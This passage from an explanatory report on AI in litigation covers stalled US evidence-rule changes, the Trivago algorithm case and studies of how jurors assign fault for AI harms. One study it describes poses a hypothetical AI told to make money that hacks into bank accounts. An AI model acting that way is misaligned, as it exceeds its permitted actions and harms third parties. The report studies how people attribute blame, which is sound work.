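Neither change is close to adoption. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

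### An algorithm in court: Trivago

An Australian case shows how a court can use expert evidence about an algorithm. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Trivago, a hotel comparison website, for misleading consumers. Trivago had advertised that it would help people find the cheapest rate for a room, and its site displayed one offer for each hotel most prominently.

Experts analysed the algorithm that chose which offer Trivago put in the top position. In 2020 the Federal Court of Australia found that the algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago per click. Trivago's own data showed that in 66.8% of listings, the algorithm had put a more expensive offer in the top position when a cheaper one was available. Trivago lost its appeal, and in 2022 the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million in penalties.

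The 66.8% figure came from comparing each highlighted offer with the others for the same hotel and counting how often a cheaper one existed. This doesn't require any theory of how the algorithm works. Evidence about the algorithm's inputs explained the result by showing that payments from booking sites influenced the ranking.

This evidence suited the regulator's case because the regulator had to prove that Trivago's statements were misleading, not that a particular customer would have paid less if Trivago had behaved properly. A customer suing for a loss would have had to prove that they would have paid less, and the overall figure would not have been enough.

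Dela Cruz (2022), in *ACM FAccT 2022*, introduces a paper by Henry Fraser, Rhyle Simcock and Aaron Snoswell on how law and computer science can together overcome opacity in litigation. Fraser and his colleagues start from the Trivago case and map explanation methods to the elements of claims for misleading conduct, negligence and product liability for safety defects. Like Buiten and colleagues, they want explanations to address the specific facts a claimant must prove.

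On that approach, the closest equivalent in the triage case to the Trivago count would be the number of urgent young walk-in patients the network marks "not urgent". That number would help prove a defect, but a negligence claim would also need the developer's test records.

### How jurors assign blame

In the United States, a jury often decides causation and fault, and jurors may not think about AI as the law requires. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American participants short descriptions of accidents involving generative AI, such as the loss of a business's data. Each participant judged two of four cases and divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself.

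About 36% of the participants whose answers passed the attention checks put some fault on the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who had started with the same division ended up in different places:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
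| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One moved the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One spread it roughly in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved blame towards the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the court deducts the victim's own share of fault, a victim who lost $100,000 can recover $90,000 under the first revised division, $88,000 under the next and $75,000 under the last.

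How often blame moved away from the deployer depends on who should take over the AI's share. If the deployer should take all of it, blame moved away in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, because some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. If the share should be spread in proportion, the figure is 27%, which counts only the answers where the victim or user received more than a proportional part. The 27% figure is better evidence of a problem, because American courts commonly spread an absent party's share in proportion. Even 27% may be too high, since people often give slightly different answers when asked twice, and Nguyen and colleagues had no group that repeated the task with the AI still on the list.

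The researchers also told some participants about rules under which a small change in the percentage of fault has a large effect on compensation, such as a rule that denies any money to a victim who is 50% at fault. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed such a threshold. The participants who gave reasons for crossing one tended to mention new facts or arguments, not the money.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about a case in which a user tells an AI system to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. When the user had specifically told the AI to hack the accounts, they rated the user's role at 82 and the AI's at 62.

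These ratings don't follow the but-for test. In both versions, the user's instruction started the events and the AI carried out the hacking, so each was probably a but-for cause. Participants seem to have given more weight to whoever decided on the hacking. They also thought the AI could foresee the harm better than the user in the first version, and the reverse in the second. A court would instead consider what the user or developer should have foreseen.

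When the developer was added to the story, participants saw the developer as an important cause and lowered their ratings for the user, but not for the AI. If a patient sues a hospital over a triage mark, the hospital might therefore benefit from telling the jury a good deal about the developer.

Neither of these experiments tested whether an explanation of the AI's output changes a verdict. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) came closer, though it measured blame rather than verdicts. In three studies with 1,153 people, an AI system's explainability made no difference to how much they blamed the system, its developers or its users. Mansi and colleagues cite research suggesting that judges may not find such explanations easy to use, because counterfactual explanations were not intuitive to them. At a trial, an expert would have time to explain the evidence, and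 the other side's expert would have time to challenge it.
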